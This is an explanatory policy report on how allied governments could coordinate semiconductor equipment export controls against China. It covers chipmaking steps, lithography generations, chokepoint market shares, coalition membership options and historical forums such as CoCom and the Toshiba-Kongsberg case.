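# Coordinating semiconductor export controls among allied states

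## How chipmaking equipment and export controls work

Semiconductor export controls are laws that require a government licence before advanced chips, the machines that make them, or the related software and know-how may leave a country or reach certain users. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands all apply such controls to chipmaking equipment bound for China. A small number of companies in those three countries and a few others make the machines, and a chip factory needs almost every type at once. If only one government blocks sales, companies elsewhere can take over the orders or develop rival machines to win them, which officials call backfilling. Coordinating the controls means getting several governments, each with its own laws and exporters to look after, to block sales of the same machines to the same buyers at roughly the same time.

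### From wafer to finished chip

Chipmaking starts with sand, which manufacturers melt to extract pure silicon, according to *How are microchips made?*, an introduction from the Belgian research institute imec. They form the silicon into a bar, slice it into thin discs called wafers and polish them. A factory then builds hundreds or thousands of identical chips on each wafer, one layer at a time, repeating much the same steps for most layers.

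The round begins with deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film over the whole wafer. The film either conducts electricity or blocks it, depending on the layer. Some machines form the film by letting gases react on the wafer's surface. The most precise machines build it up roughly one layer of atoms at a time.

The next step, lithography, gives the layer its pattern. A coating machine spreads a light-sensitive liquid, the photoresist, over the film. The lithography machine then works as a projector, according to its largest maker, the Dutch company ASML. Light passes through a plate that carries the pattern (the mask), and optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. The machine shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. A chemical bath then dissolves part of the photoresist, leaving a stencil.

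An etching machine removes the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare, usually with an electrically charged gas. On advanced chips, it has to cut holes and trenches many times deeper than they are wide without widening them. Cleaning machines then strip off the leftover photoresist and wash away residue and particles, because a speck too small to see can break a circuit line.

Measurement machines check the result. Some look for defects, while others measure the width of the lines, the thickness of the film and how precisely the new layer lines up with the one beneath. The German laser maker TRUMPF, which supplies the industry, warns that tiny errors can ruin whole batches of millions of chips, so factories measure throughout production. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, an explainer for ASML, adds a step she calls ionization, in which a machine fires charged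 atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts electricity.

The factory repeats this round dozens of times. An advanced chip can need more than a thousand operations over several months before a laser or saw cuts up the wafer and another plant packages the pieces. A factory that lacks one essential type of machine can't finish the chip. This is why policymakers are interested in chokepoint equipment, which chipmakers need and no restricted country makes in volume at comparable quality.

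### EUV and immersion DUV lithography

Governments argue mostly about the two newest generations of lithography machines, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) and extreme ultraviolet (EUV). CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a think-tank paper written soon after the three governments reached an understanding in January 2023, ranks five generations. The oldest, I-line, was in wide use by the mid-1980s. Three kinds of DUV machine followed, ending with immersion DUV in the mid-2000s. EUV machines are the most advanced.

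What separates the generations is mainly how fine a pattern each can print in one exposure. Engineers estimate that limit with the Rayleigh criterion:

$$\text{smallest half-pitch} = k_1 \times \frac{\text{wavelength}}{\text{numerical aperture}}$$

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process, and in a single exposure it can't fall below 0.25.

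An immersion DUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). In air its numerical aperture would be below 1, but a film of water between the lens and the wafer raises it to 1.35. The formula then gives a limit of about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so the limit drops to about 10 nanometres even with a numerical aperture of only 0.33. Factories work somewhat above both limits.

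Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. A laser produces the light by vaporising droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Each machine costs more than $150 million, and ASML is the only company that makes them, according to Evertiq's *Zooming in on the machine that prints microchips* (2025).

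A factory without EUV can still make advanced chips, and much of the policy debate depends on how it does so. On a typical 7-nanometre chip, the tightest lines repeat every 30 to 40 nanometres. ("7-nanometre" and "5-nanometre" are labels for generations of chips, or nodes, and no longer match any particular dimension.) That is about half the spacing that one immersion exposure can manage, so the factory makes the layer in several steps, a technique called multi-patterning. In the simplest version, it splits the pattern between two masks. It prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer with fresh photoresist, and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Another version needs only one exposure. The factory deposits a film over the printed lines, etches it away everywhere except on the sides of the lines, and then removes the original lines. This leaves two thin walls in place of each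 line, and a second round makes four.

Every extra pass takes machine time, adds deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement, and risks misaligning the layers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a process needs thirty additional steps and each one spoils 1 per cent of the chips. The factory would lose about a quarter of its output from these steps alone. A commercial chipmaker with access to EUV has little reason to accept this lower output on its finest layers, but a chipmaker without access may well accept it if its government is willing to cover the financial losses.

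Chinese companies bought older immersion machines in bulk before controls covered them, and have used multi-patterning on those machines to make more advanced chips than a single exposure would allow, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, which argues for tighter allied controls. An American government commission on AI had anticipated this problem in 2021. In a passage that CSIS quotes, it recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands presumptively refuse licences for both EUV and immersion machines, to slow China's production of 7- and 5-nanometre chips "at scale". Withholding EUV alone makes advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China, but doesn't stop China from making them.

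### Why governments restrict the machines

American officials justify the controls mainly on military grounds. Developers train and run AI systems on large numbers of advanced chips, and armed forces can use such systems. According to Park's *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026), the controls are meant to deny China the computing power for the next generation of AI and for advanced military capabilities. The committee text of the MATCH Act, an American bill that would press allied governments to adopt matching controls, opens with the same reasoning. It describes AI and similar applications as "transforming military affairs and the balance of power" (U.S. Congress, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). The United States also made an effort in its October 2022 rules to connect chips with China's nuclear weapons and missile programmes. CSIS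 points to a legal motive, since many export control powers, in the United States and elsewhere, apply only to weapons of mass destruction.

Governments can restrict chips themselves, as the United States does, but blocking the sale of a chipmaking machine has a larger effect because the buyer loses every chip the machine would have printed over a working life of many years. Machines are probably also harder to smuggle. American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based customer of the chip designer Nvidia, took part in efforts to smuggle Nvidia products into China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026); the company denies wrongdoing. The same scheme is hard to imagine with a lithography machine, which needs its maker's engineers to install it and keep it running.

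Chipmaking machines last for years, and a late licence requirement does nothing about those already in Chinese factories. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, defended the MATCH Act by saying "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips" (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). This is arguably true of machines not yet sold, but plainly too strong given the ones China already has.

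Supporters of the controls have different aims. The October 2022 rules let Chinese companies keep making older chips as long as they did not make advanced ones. Just Security also wants to use equipment controls to stop China from dominating "foundational" chips, the older kinds used in cars and refrigerators, because it fears Chinese leaders could use that dominance for economic coercion. Michael Baumgartner, the congressman who introduced the MATCH Act, speaks of protecting American workers as well as American security. An ally may accept the military argument but resist the commercial one, particularly if its own companies would lose sales. The Chinese government calls the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

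### The parts of an export control

An export control has several parts, and two governments can agree on one while differing on the rest. Suppose an American company wanted to sell an etching machine in late 2022 to SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips (chips that compute rather than store data).

A company exporting chipmaking equipment would first check the control list, the official catalogue of goods that need a licence. Its entries describe what a machine can do and seldom name a brand. In October 2022 the United States added an entry covering eleven types of equipment that are useful only for advanced chips. "Advanced" meant the 16-nanometre generation or better for logic chips, 18 nanometres or less for DRAM memory, and 128 or more stacked layers for NAND flash memory.

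If the machine is on the list, the company applies for a licence, and officials decide the application under a licensing policy. They may weigh each case on its merits, or they may start from a presumption of denial, refusing unless the applicant shows a strong reason for approval. CSIS describes a presumption of denial as a ban in practice. A government can tighten or loosen its licensing policy without amending the list, and it does not always have to announce the change. Two countries with identical lists can therefore allow quite different sales.

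Export controls also differ in which buyers they cover. A countrywide control applies to every buyer in a named country, and the United States used this type for the eleven advanced types of equipment. An end-user control applies only to named companies or factories. An end-use control depends on what the buyer does with the machine, and the October 2022 rules used this type for the much longer list of equipment that works for both old and new chips. As a result, SMIC's 14-nanometre plants faced a presumption of denial on all equipment, while its 28-nanometre plants could still buy the general-purpose machines but none of the eleven advanced types.

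End-user and end-use controls spare ordinary trade, but they work only if the exporter and the government know what goes on inside a factory, and if the machine stays where the seller delivered it. A countrywide control removes most of that guesswork but also blocks many harmless sales. Governments often combine the two approaches. The MATCH Act as first introduced would have barred DUV lithography machines from all of China and also named five Chinese chip companies for restriction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

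Countrywide controls usually exempt some factories. Several foreign chipmakers own plants in China, and in 2022 the American government reviewed applications from companies based in trusted countries case by case. It soon gave Taiwanese and South Korean companies one-year authorisations to keep supplying their plants there. The committee text of the MATCH Act also exempts existing plants from its countrywide controls, as long as they remain owned by companies from outside China and the other countries of concern.

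The last part is servicing, the only one that affects machines already sold. Chipmaking machines drift out of adjustment, wear out parts and need new software, and manufacturers have much of the expertise needed to maintain them. A government can also require a licence for that help. The committee text from the U.S. Congress defines servicing very broadly, covering installation, calibration, repair, remote diagnosis, training and advice on good maintenance. Under a strict servicing control, machines stockpiled before an export ban could gradually deteriorate. How quickly this happens depends on how much of the work Chinese engineers can do themselves.

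These controls apply to goods that leave a government's own territory, but the American government also claims control over some goods that never pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The de minimis rule covers foreign-made goods whose controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value.

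### Timeline

- 7 October 2022: The United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.
- 23 July 2023: Japan's licence requirements for advanced chipmaking equipment took effect.
- 1 September 2023: Dutch licence requirements took effect, covering the more advanced immersion DUV machines.
- September 2024: The Netherlands extended its requirements to older immersion machines.
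- December 2024: The United States announced a further broad set of controls on China's production of advanced chips.
- December 2025: The United States launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on AI and chip supply chains.
- April 2026: Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in both chambers, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April.
- 9 December 2026: The MATCH Act was in the House's final version of the annual defence policy bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, The Business Times reported; it was not yet law.

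## Which countries have to take part

A government looking for partners has to find out which machines China can't make for itself and which countries make them. The committee text of the MATCH Act turns this into a legal test. The bill isn't law, but its test is a useful starting point because the result would determine which governments Washington presses to adopt controls.

### The chokepoint test

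Under the U.S. Congress text, an item is chokepoint equipment if no "country of concern" produces it in high volume and at a quality comparable to the global market leader's. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, though only China comes close to competing. Production must meet both the volume and quality tests before an item stops qualifying, so etching machines would still qualify if Chinese companies sold thousands of inferior ones a year or built only a dozen excellent ones.

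The bill doesn't define "high volume" or "comparable". Officials would have 90 days to choose a method and draw up a list, then repeat the review every year for five years. Some items go on the list whatever they conclude, including any equipment that the United States or an allied supplier already licenses under a presumption of denial.

The test also covers parts, and the bill suggests that officials assess several, including optics, lasers, deep ultraviolet light sources and the generators that power the charged gas in an etching machine. Any country that produces chokepoint equipment and is not a country of concern is an "allied supplier country", so a country could qualify by making one essential part, even if it never exports a finished machine.

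The best public figures for applying the test come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which calculated each country's share of world sales in 2024. The last column shows the share left after subtracting those of the countries CSET lists.

| Machine type, 2024 (% of world sales) | United States | Japan | Netherlands | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | – | 17 | 79 | about 0 | 4 |
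| Dry etching | 59 | 29 | – | 11 | 1 |
| Deposition | 61 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 6 |

Lithography easily meets the test. China's main lithography company has 4 per cent of the market for I-line machines, which factories use to make older kinds of chip, and almost none of the market for more advanced machines. No Chinese company had produced a commercially viable immersion or EUV machine by late 2025, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP.

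Etching is harder to judge. Dry etching, which uses charged gas, was an $18.5 billion market in 2024, so China's 11 per cent share was worth about $2 billion. An official could reasonably call that high volume, and the decision would then rest on quality. *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin's guide to lesser-known chokepoints, reports that the Chinese company AMEC has supplied etching machines for 7- and 5-nanometre production in Taiwan, but not for the finest features. Machines that etch the finest features would therefore still count as chokepoint equipment, while simpler ones might not, depending on how finely officials divide the category.

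Dry stripping machines, which remove leftover photoresist, probably fail the test, since China ties with Japan for first place at 35 per cent. But the largest seller is Mattson Technology, an American-based company that a Beijing investor bought in 2016, and CSET counts its sales as Chinese. The bill refers to what a country "produces", so officials would have to decide whether ownership or location matters.

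Chinese companies have 10 per cent of the market for physical vapour deposition machines, a common type. They have less than 1 per cent of the market for atomic layer deposition machines, which build films one layer of atoms at a time, so those machines clearly qualify.

Measurement is the least certain of the four types. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), a former White House official's testimony to Congress, attributes 100 per cent of the measurement and inspection market to five American, Dutch and Japanese companies. That can't be quite right, because the market researcher DRI lists several other makers, including Hitachi High-Tech and Lasertec of Japan and Nova and Camtek of Israel. Still, the Chinese share is probably small. 24/7 Wall St.'s *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) lists heat treatment, sputtering, polishing and cleaning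 among the types in which Chinese suppliers had made inroads, but not measurement.

### The United States, Japan and the Netherlands

Five companies sell 80 to 85 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment, the House Select Committee on the CCP estimates. Three are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), one is Dutch (ASML) and one is Japanese (Tokyo Electron). The International Trade Administration's *2016 Top Markets Report Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* already put the three countries' combined share at over 90 per cent of what was then a $37 billion market. By 2025 the market had grown to $136.2 billion, and ASML alone took $27.5 billion, about a fifth, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*.

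American companies lead in etching, deposition and polishing, and KLA specialises in measurement. American companies also make parts that foreign machines need, such as the light sources that Cymer, a company in California, supplies for ASML's immersion machines. No coalition could do without the United States, but the American government has no finished lithography machines to withhold.

The Netherlands has to take part because it makes almost all advanced lithography machines. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines and accounts for 90 per cent of immersion machine shipments, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). If the Dutch government left the group of allied states, Chinese factories could buy the type of machine that Chinese industry is furthest from making.

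Japan also matters, though less obviously, because the Japanese company Nikon is the only maker of immersion machines besides ASML. ASML shipped 129 of them in 2024, so if that was 90 per cent of the world total, Nikon shipped about 14. Chinese buyers took around 90 of ASML's machines. If ASML had sold none to China, Nikon could have replaced about one in six of those by sending China everything it made.

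Japan also has near-monopolies. According to Lin's figures from about 2021, two Japanese companies, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96 per cent of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist for DUV and EUV lithography. Two others, JEOL and NuFlare, made 91 per cent of the electron-beam machines that draw very fine patterns. Without Japan, the controls would have gaps at several manufacturing steps, including dry etching, where Japan supplies nearly a third of the equipment.

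### Germany and the other European suppliers

ASML sold 535 machines of all kinds in 2025 and had 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. It could presumably replace most of those suppliers in time, but it could not replace the German optics maker Carl Zeiss SMT, its only source of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics. The House Select Committee quotes ASML's warning to investors that it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business without Zeiss.

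The Dutch monopoly on EUV depends on German companies as well as on ASML. An ordinary mirror would absorb EUV light, so ASML and the German company Zeiss developed mirrors with more than 100 precisely engineered layers, as ASML's *Our business strategy* explains. TRUMPF, also German, makes the laser that vaporises tin droplets to produce the light.

If Germany refused to take part, German parts could help Chinese companies build their own lithography machines, although ASML's finished machines would still need a Dutch licence to go to China. These companies lack optics of Zeiss's quality and have turned to less efficient designs, according to the House Select Committee. The Biden administration wanted Berlin to get Zeiss to ship fewer such components to China, and Dutch officials also hoped that Germany would join the controls, according to the news report *US calls for Netherlands, Germany,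 South Korea, Japan to tighten chip curbs*.

Analysts disagree about how urgent it is to control parts for chipmaking machines. The American Enterprise Institute accepts that China might buy restricted parts through other countries and assemble the machines at home, but considers this much harder than buying finished ones, so it would control whole machines first and parts later. McGuire sees more immediate harm in leaving parts uncontrolled. The United States has barred most Chinese equipment makers from buying American parts, but companies in allied countries may still sell them parts, except those designed specially for machines under countrywide control. Chinese makers can often switch suppliers because many machines work with competing versions of the same part.

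The number of governments a control needs depends on how many countries sell a good substitute for the part, and a supplier's total sales are a poor guide to that. Nobody else makes Zeiss's EUV optics, so Germany could control them alone. Companies in several countries make vacuum pumps and power generators, so controls on those work only if all of their governments join. The United States and Japan are the largest suppliers of such parts, so Japan is at least as important as Germany for controlling them.

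Other European countries have narrower strengths. By Lin's older figures, EV Group of Austria made 83 per cent of the machines that align and bond wafers, and SUSS MicroTec of Germany made another 13 per cent. Lin notes that American policymakers gave these machines little attention in early controls and suggests that they reconsider. Controls on bonding machines would be nearly useless without Austria's participation. Bonding has also become more important because chipmakers increasingly stack chips and memory.

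Sweden's Mycronic made 97 per cent of the laser machines that draw patterns without a mask. These machines are too slow for mass production, but mask makers use them to make the masks for lithography machines, according to The Machine Behind AI, an online guide to the industry. Electron-beam machines from Japan draw the finest masks, so if Sweden did not take part, the controls would have a small gap for advanced chips and a larger one for older chips. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, has VAT, the leading maker of the vacuum valves used throughout a chip factory. Belgium has the research institute imec but no comparable machine maker.

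These countries sometimes act together politically. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act at a meeting of EU trade ministers in late November 2026, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that relays POLITICO's coverage. France and Portugal have little chipmaking equipment to withhold. A government that invites only the Netherlands and Germany may find itself negotiating with much of the EU.

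### South Korea, Israel and Singapore

Companies from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Israel and South Korea won new Chinese customers and sold more to existing ones as American controls tightened, according to a think-tank paper reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2024). Companies outside the group of three are evidently willing to fill gaps, but their ability to do so depends on what they make.

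South Korean companies sell stripping machines and the less advanced kinds of coating machine, and they have foreign competitors in both markets. A control on the most advanced machines would lose little of its effect without South Korea. A rule that bars named Chinese factories from buying any equipment would lose more, because South Korean companies could supply them with ordinary machines. The Biden administration wanted South Korea in the agreement too. The country is also a major producer of memory chips and bought $25.8 billion of equipment in 2025, so its cooperation has value beyond its own machines.

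Israel matters because two of its companies, Nova and Camtek, compete with KLA in parts of the market for measurement machines. A Chinese factory that lost access to American measurement machines would probably turn to them early. Israel is not in the group of three or in the larger groups that analysts have proposed.

Singapore is strongest in packaging, the work done after a factory has finished the wafer. Lin puts its share of the market for integrated assembly machines at 98 per cent. It is less clear how much China needs these machines. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* states that China has matched foreign capabilities in packaging and testing, but CSET found that Chinese companies had lost ground since 2019 in conventional assembly machines. Either way, a coalition that restricts only wafer-making equipment can work without Singapore's own companies.

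Foreign companies also build machines in Singapore, where Applied Materials, for example, has a large factory. Market shares based on a company's nationality don't show this, but export laws usually depend on where a machine ships from. Until December 2024, foreign subsidiaries of American and allied companies could sell some equipment to certain blacklisted Chinese factories without a licence, according to McGuire. The United States then used its foreign direct product rule to stop these sales, exempting 33 allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea, Israel or Singapore. If these three countries don't take part, American law already fills part of the gap for the machines and factories the rule covers, provided that their companies comply.

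### What a coalition covers

A chip factory needs every essential type of machine, so the scarcest type limits how many new factories China can equip. This matters when choosing which countries to include.

Suppose a coalition sells China nothing, while every company outside it, including China's own, sells its entire output to Chinese factories. This is generous to China. Factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, bought $49.3 billion of the $135.1 billion of equipment sold worldwide in 2025, according to Evertiq's *Semiconductor equipment billings reached $135B in 2025* (2026). That is 36.5 per cent, and the calculation assumes that they need the same share of every machine type to keep expanding at that pace. The most they could achieve is then

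$$\text{share of need met} = \min_i \frac{1 - C_i}{0.365}$$

where $C_i$ is the coalition's share of sales at step $i$, and the result can't exceed 100 per cent.

The figures for lithography, dry etching and deposition come from CSET, with the American share of lithography taken as zero. The measurement figures are invented because there are no usable national ones: 60 per cent for the United States, 15 for Japan, 5 for the Netherlands, 10 for Israel and 10 for everyone else.

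| Coalition (% of world sales) | Lithography | Dry etching | Deposition | Measurement (invented) | Average | China's need others could meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 0 | 59 | 61 | 60 | 45 | 100 |
| United States and Netherlands | 79 | 59 | 72 | 65 | 69 | 58 |
| United States and Japan | 17 | 88 | 76 | 75 | 64 | 33 |
| All three | 96 | 88 | 87 | 80 | 88 | 11 |
| All three and Israel | 96 | 88 | 87 | 90 | 90 | 11 |

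The United States alone controls 45 per cent of the equipment on average, yet companies elsewhere could in principle meet China's entire need. The two pairs show the problem with averages more clearly. The United States and the Netherlands have the higher average, but they leave 21 per cent of lithography outside the coalition, enough for 58 per cent of China's need. The United States and Japan are more restrictive because they leave only 12 per cent of dry etching outside, enough for a third of China's need. Dropping the invented column doesn't change which pair has the higher average or which is more restrictive.

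Adding the Netherlands to the United States and Japan cuts the figure from 33 to 11 per cent, because lithography becomes the scarcest step. The longer-term effect is larger. China's share of dry etching rose by nine percentage points between 2019 and 2024, while its share of lithography barely changed. If Chinese companies eventually met all of their country's need for etching, deposition and measurement machines, but still made no lithography machines worth buying, American and Japanese controls alone would no longer constrain China, since it could buy lithography machines from the Netherlands. Controls by all three countries would still limit China to 11 per cent.

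Including Israel improves the average but changes nothing else, because measurement isn't the scarcest step. Its participation would still matter if lithography controls failed, or if a government wanted to stop a particular Chinese factory from replacing its measurement machines. Including Germany would barely change any figure in the table, even though ASML can't build a machine without German parts. The table uses sales of finished machines, which don't show who makes the parts.

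The results are rough because CSET relies on revenue that companies report, and it warns that market share lags behind technical progress. Its lithography figure also combines EUV with much older machines. Dutch and Japanese companies make all the EUV and immersion lithography machines on sale, so for advanced chips the 11 per cent is close to zero. However, the calculation covers only new machines. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that China already has several hundred DUV machines, which it would keep whichever countries took part.

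### Proposals for membership

Governments and analysts have suggested several groups, some of them for purposes other than export controls.

| Group | Members | Main gap in equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Existing three | United States, Japan, Netherlands | German parts, Israeli measurement machines |
| Chip 4 | United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Nearly all advanced lithography |
| Chip 4 plus the Netherlands | The four above and the Netherlands | German parts, Israeli measurement machines |
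| Seven-country alliance | The five above, Germany and the United Kingdom, with the EU observing | Israeli measurement machines, Austrian bonding machines, Swiss valves |
| Suppliers only | Every country that makes chokepoint equipment or parts | Depends on which items officials list |

The Biden administration proposed Chip 4, a group made up of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These four would account for only 21 per cent of the market for lithography machines, even if South Korean and Taiwanese companies made every machine that CSET counts under "others". The group is therefore much better suited to talks about chip supply and subsidies than to a ban on equipment exports. Including Taiwan in any such group also raises separate diplomatic problems.

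Adding the Netherlands fixes the obvious gap. Clarke and Eads (2023), in *Chip Four Alliance Plus the Netherlands*, consider the same five members but worry mainly about ownership. They argue that Chinese and Russian companies had already invested across these countries' chip industries and gained access to research and know-how that later restrictions can't take back. If so, export controls need to be paired with investment controls. For example, Mattson's sale to a Beijing investor gave China a leading position in one type of machine without any machine crossing a border.

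The seven-country proposal, which The Diplomat published under the name "Semi7", adds Germany and the United Kingdom. According to the proposal, existing groups have too few members to see the whole supply chain, while worldwide bodies have too many to agree. The members would begin by mapping the supply chain together, which would be useful because public figures on measurement and parts are poor. Including Germany makes this group stronger on lithography than the group of five. The case for including the United Kingdom is weaker if the aim is to control equipment, because the country's best-known asset is Arm, which licenses chip designs.

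The article addresses the objection that the seven governments see the Chinese threat differently. It argues that all of them except Taiwan worry about how much of the world's chipmaking takes place in Taiwan. That worry is a good reason to build factories elsewhere, but it gives a Dutch or German minister no particular reason to block a sale to Shanghai. The article calls joint defensive measures, such as export controls, the most complicated part of the plan. A Semi7 might well agree on maps and subsidies but then fail to agree on export controls.

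Observer status for the EU also would not commit Austria or Sweden to anything, since the EU can't require its members to control semiconductor technology, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*.

The MATCH Act's definition implies a group made up only of suppliers. Every member would have something to withhold, and no government could block a decision that didn't affect it. It is hard to decide which products should count, though. A short list of finished machines would limit the group to the existing three countries. Adding optics and lasers would bring in Germany, and adding bonding machines, valves and measurement equipment would bring in Austria, Switzerland and Israel. The list could also change each year as Chinese companies catch up, and a government might hesitate to pass a law for a group it could leave a year later. CSIS says the Netherlands, Germany,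 South Korea, Japan and Taiwan hold key chokepoints, but it considers the whole AI and chip supply chain, so its list is longer than one based on equipment alone.

### A small group or a large one

The main argument for a small group is speed, because Chinese companies buy whatever they expect to lose access to. They were already doing so before October 2022, which is one reason the United States acted before its allies, as CSIS explained soon after the deal with Japan and the Netherlands. The larger Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members include Russia and decide by consensus, can take up to three years to add an item to its control lists.

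The group of three wasn't fast either. Japan's rules took effect more than nine months after the American ones, and the first Dutch rules nearly eleven months after. Dutch licence requirements for older immersion machines came almost two years after the American rules. China had bought 15 to 20 immersion machines a year from ASML in 2021 and 2022, according to McGuire, and in 2024 it bought about 90. Three governments can coordinate more easily than forty-two, but each still has to change its own rules and deal with its own exporters.

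The need for secrecy is another reason to keep the group small, since Chinese buyers can learn from an open negotiation what to order next. The three governments never published the details of their January 2023 understanding, so outsiders can't check whether each government is keeping its promises. The American Enterprise Institute, which wants tighter controls, calls for a binding and public agreement. Governments could probably negotiate in private and still make the agreement public by publishing it on the day it takes effect.

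The best-documented backfilling so far came from inside the group of three, although a larger group would in principle leave fewer gaps, as its supporters argue. Citing the House Select Committee, McGuire told Congress that between 2022 and 2024 ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American firms could not freely sell to. Their total revenue from China rose by only about half. Adding South Korea or Israel to the group would not have stopped those sales, though closer agreement between Washington, Tokyo and The Hague might have.

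China spent $38 billion with the five largest chip equipment makers in 2024, or 39 per cent of their revenue, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Adding a country to the export controls brings new losses without reducing those of existing members, but it can reassure a company that a foreign rival won't take the orders it gives up. Lam Research or Tokyo Electron would value that reassurance in etching, where several companies compete, but it would matter little to ASML in EUV lithography, where it has no rival.

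A larger coalition may be better protected against retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned of consequences if the Dutch followed American policy, saying "China won't just swallow this". Beijing would find it harder to single out one government among seven than among three. More members could also help compensate allies for the costs of the controls. Park argues that the United States has to acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies if it wants their cooperation to last.

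On this evidence, the best size for the group depends on the machine being controlled. For advanced lithography, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands are indispensable. Germany is the most valuable addition because its participation would close off the optics that a Chinese competitor most needs, though a fourth member would slow the group down a little. A control on measurement machines would also need Israel, and one on wafer bonding would need Austria. Those governments could join for the items their companies make, without a vote on everything else.

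## What form the forum should take

Governments have tried several ways of coordinating export controls since 1949. CoCom, a Western committee in Paris, ran the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc until 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it in 1996. More recently the United States has worked through an unpublished understanding with Japan and the Netherlands, a Trade and Technology Council with the EU, a four-government group called Chip 4, and the Pax Silica declaration.

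The table compares them on the points that matter most for chipmaking equipment. A dash means the forum has no control list to change.

| Forum | Who can block a list change | Binding | Members see each other's licence decisions | Speed of list changes | Target named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Any member | No treaty, but members mostly complied | Yes, when a member asked for an exception | Reviews every few years | Yes |
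| Wassenaar Arrangement | Any member, including Russia | No | Mainly refusals, afterwards | Up to three years | No |
| Three-country understanding | Each government, for its own list | Apparently not | Unknown | Six to seven months to the first new rules | Not in public |
| Trade and Technology Council | – | No | General practice only | – | No fixed target |
| Chip 4 | – | No | No | – | No |
| Pax Silica | – | No | No | – | No |

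### CoCom

The United States and its main European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949. It grew to 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. Delegates met in Paris and kept their discussions secret. CoCom had no treaty and relied on member governments to put its decisions into national law.

The committee kept separate lists for arms, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. The industrial list is the closest precursor to today's controls on chipmaking equipment. Members reviewed it every few years, and every member had to agree to any change.

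A company that wanted to sell a listed machine to Moscow first applied to its own government. For less advanced items, that government could approve the sale and tell the committee in Paris. For the rest, it sent the committee an exception request describing the machine, the buyer and the intended use, and the other governments considered it. One objection was enough to defeat the request. The government could still have allowed the sale, but this rarely happened.

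The unanimity rule had opposite effects on the list and on the exceptions. One reluctant member could keep a new item off the list, which made the list shorter. One strict member could block an exception, which made the embargo on listed items tighter. If each of $n$ members agrees to a proposal with probability $p$, and they decide independently, then

$$P(\text{proposal passes}) = p^n$$

Suppose, for illustration, that approval must be unanimous and each member independently has a 95 per cent chance of approving a proposal. The proposal would pass 86 per cent of the time among three members, 42 per cent among CoCom's 17 and 12 per cent among Wassenaar's 42. Real governments trade favours rather than decide independently, and CoCom approved most of the exception requests it received in the 1970s. Still, the calculation gives some idea of why a large committee struggles to add items, and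 why a new one might want unanimity for exceptions but an easier rule for additions.

The lack of a treaty mattered when a large member changed its mind. In 1952, during the Korean War, the members adopted stricter controls on exports to China than on exports to the Soviet Union. Britain wanted the trade back, and in 1957 it announced that it would drop the extra restrictions despite American objections. Most of the other members followed.

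### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

CoCom's best-known failure happened even though the members had agreed on what to ban. Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union several large milling machines, with computer controllers from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker. The machines could cut the complicated curves of quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine knew CoCom would not allow the sale, so its licence application described a simpler model that didn't need the committee's approval. Japanese officials accepted the description and never asked CoCom for an exception.

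A former employee of the trading company that arranged the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985. The Japanese government investigated and at first found nothing wrong. The case became public only in 1987, after American officials had pressed Tokyo and Oslo with more evidence.

Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine and two of its employees, and the chairman and president of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned. In 1988 Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and barred both parent companies from American government contracts. Japan also lengthened prison terms for illegal exports and hired more licensing staff. CoCom's members agreed to enforce the rules more strictly and to shorten their control list. It is less clear how much the machines helped the Soviet navy, because its submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

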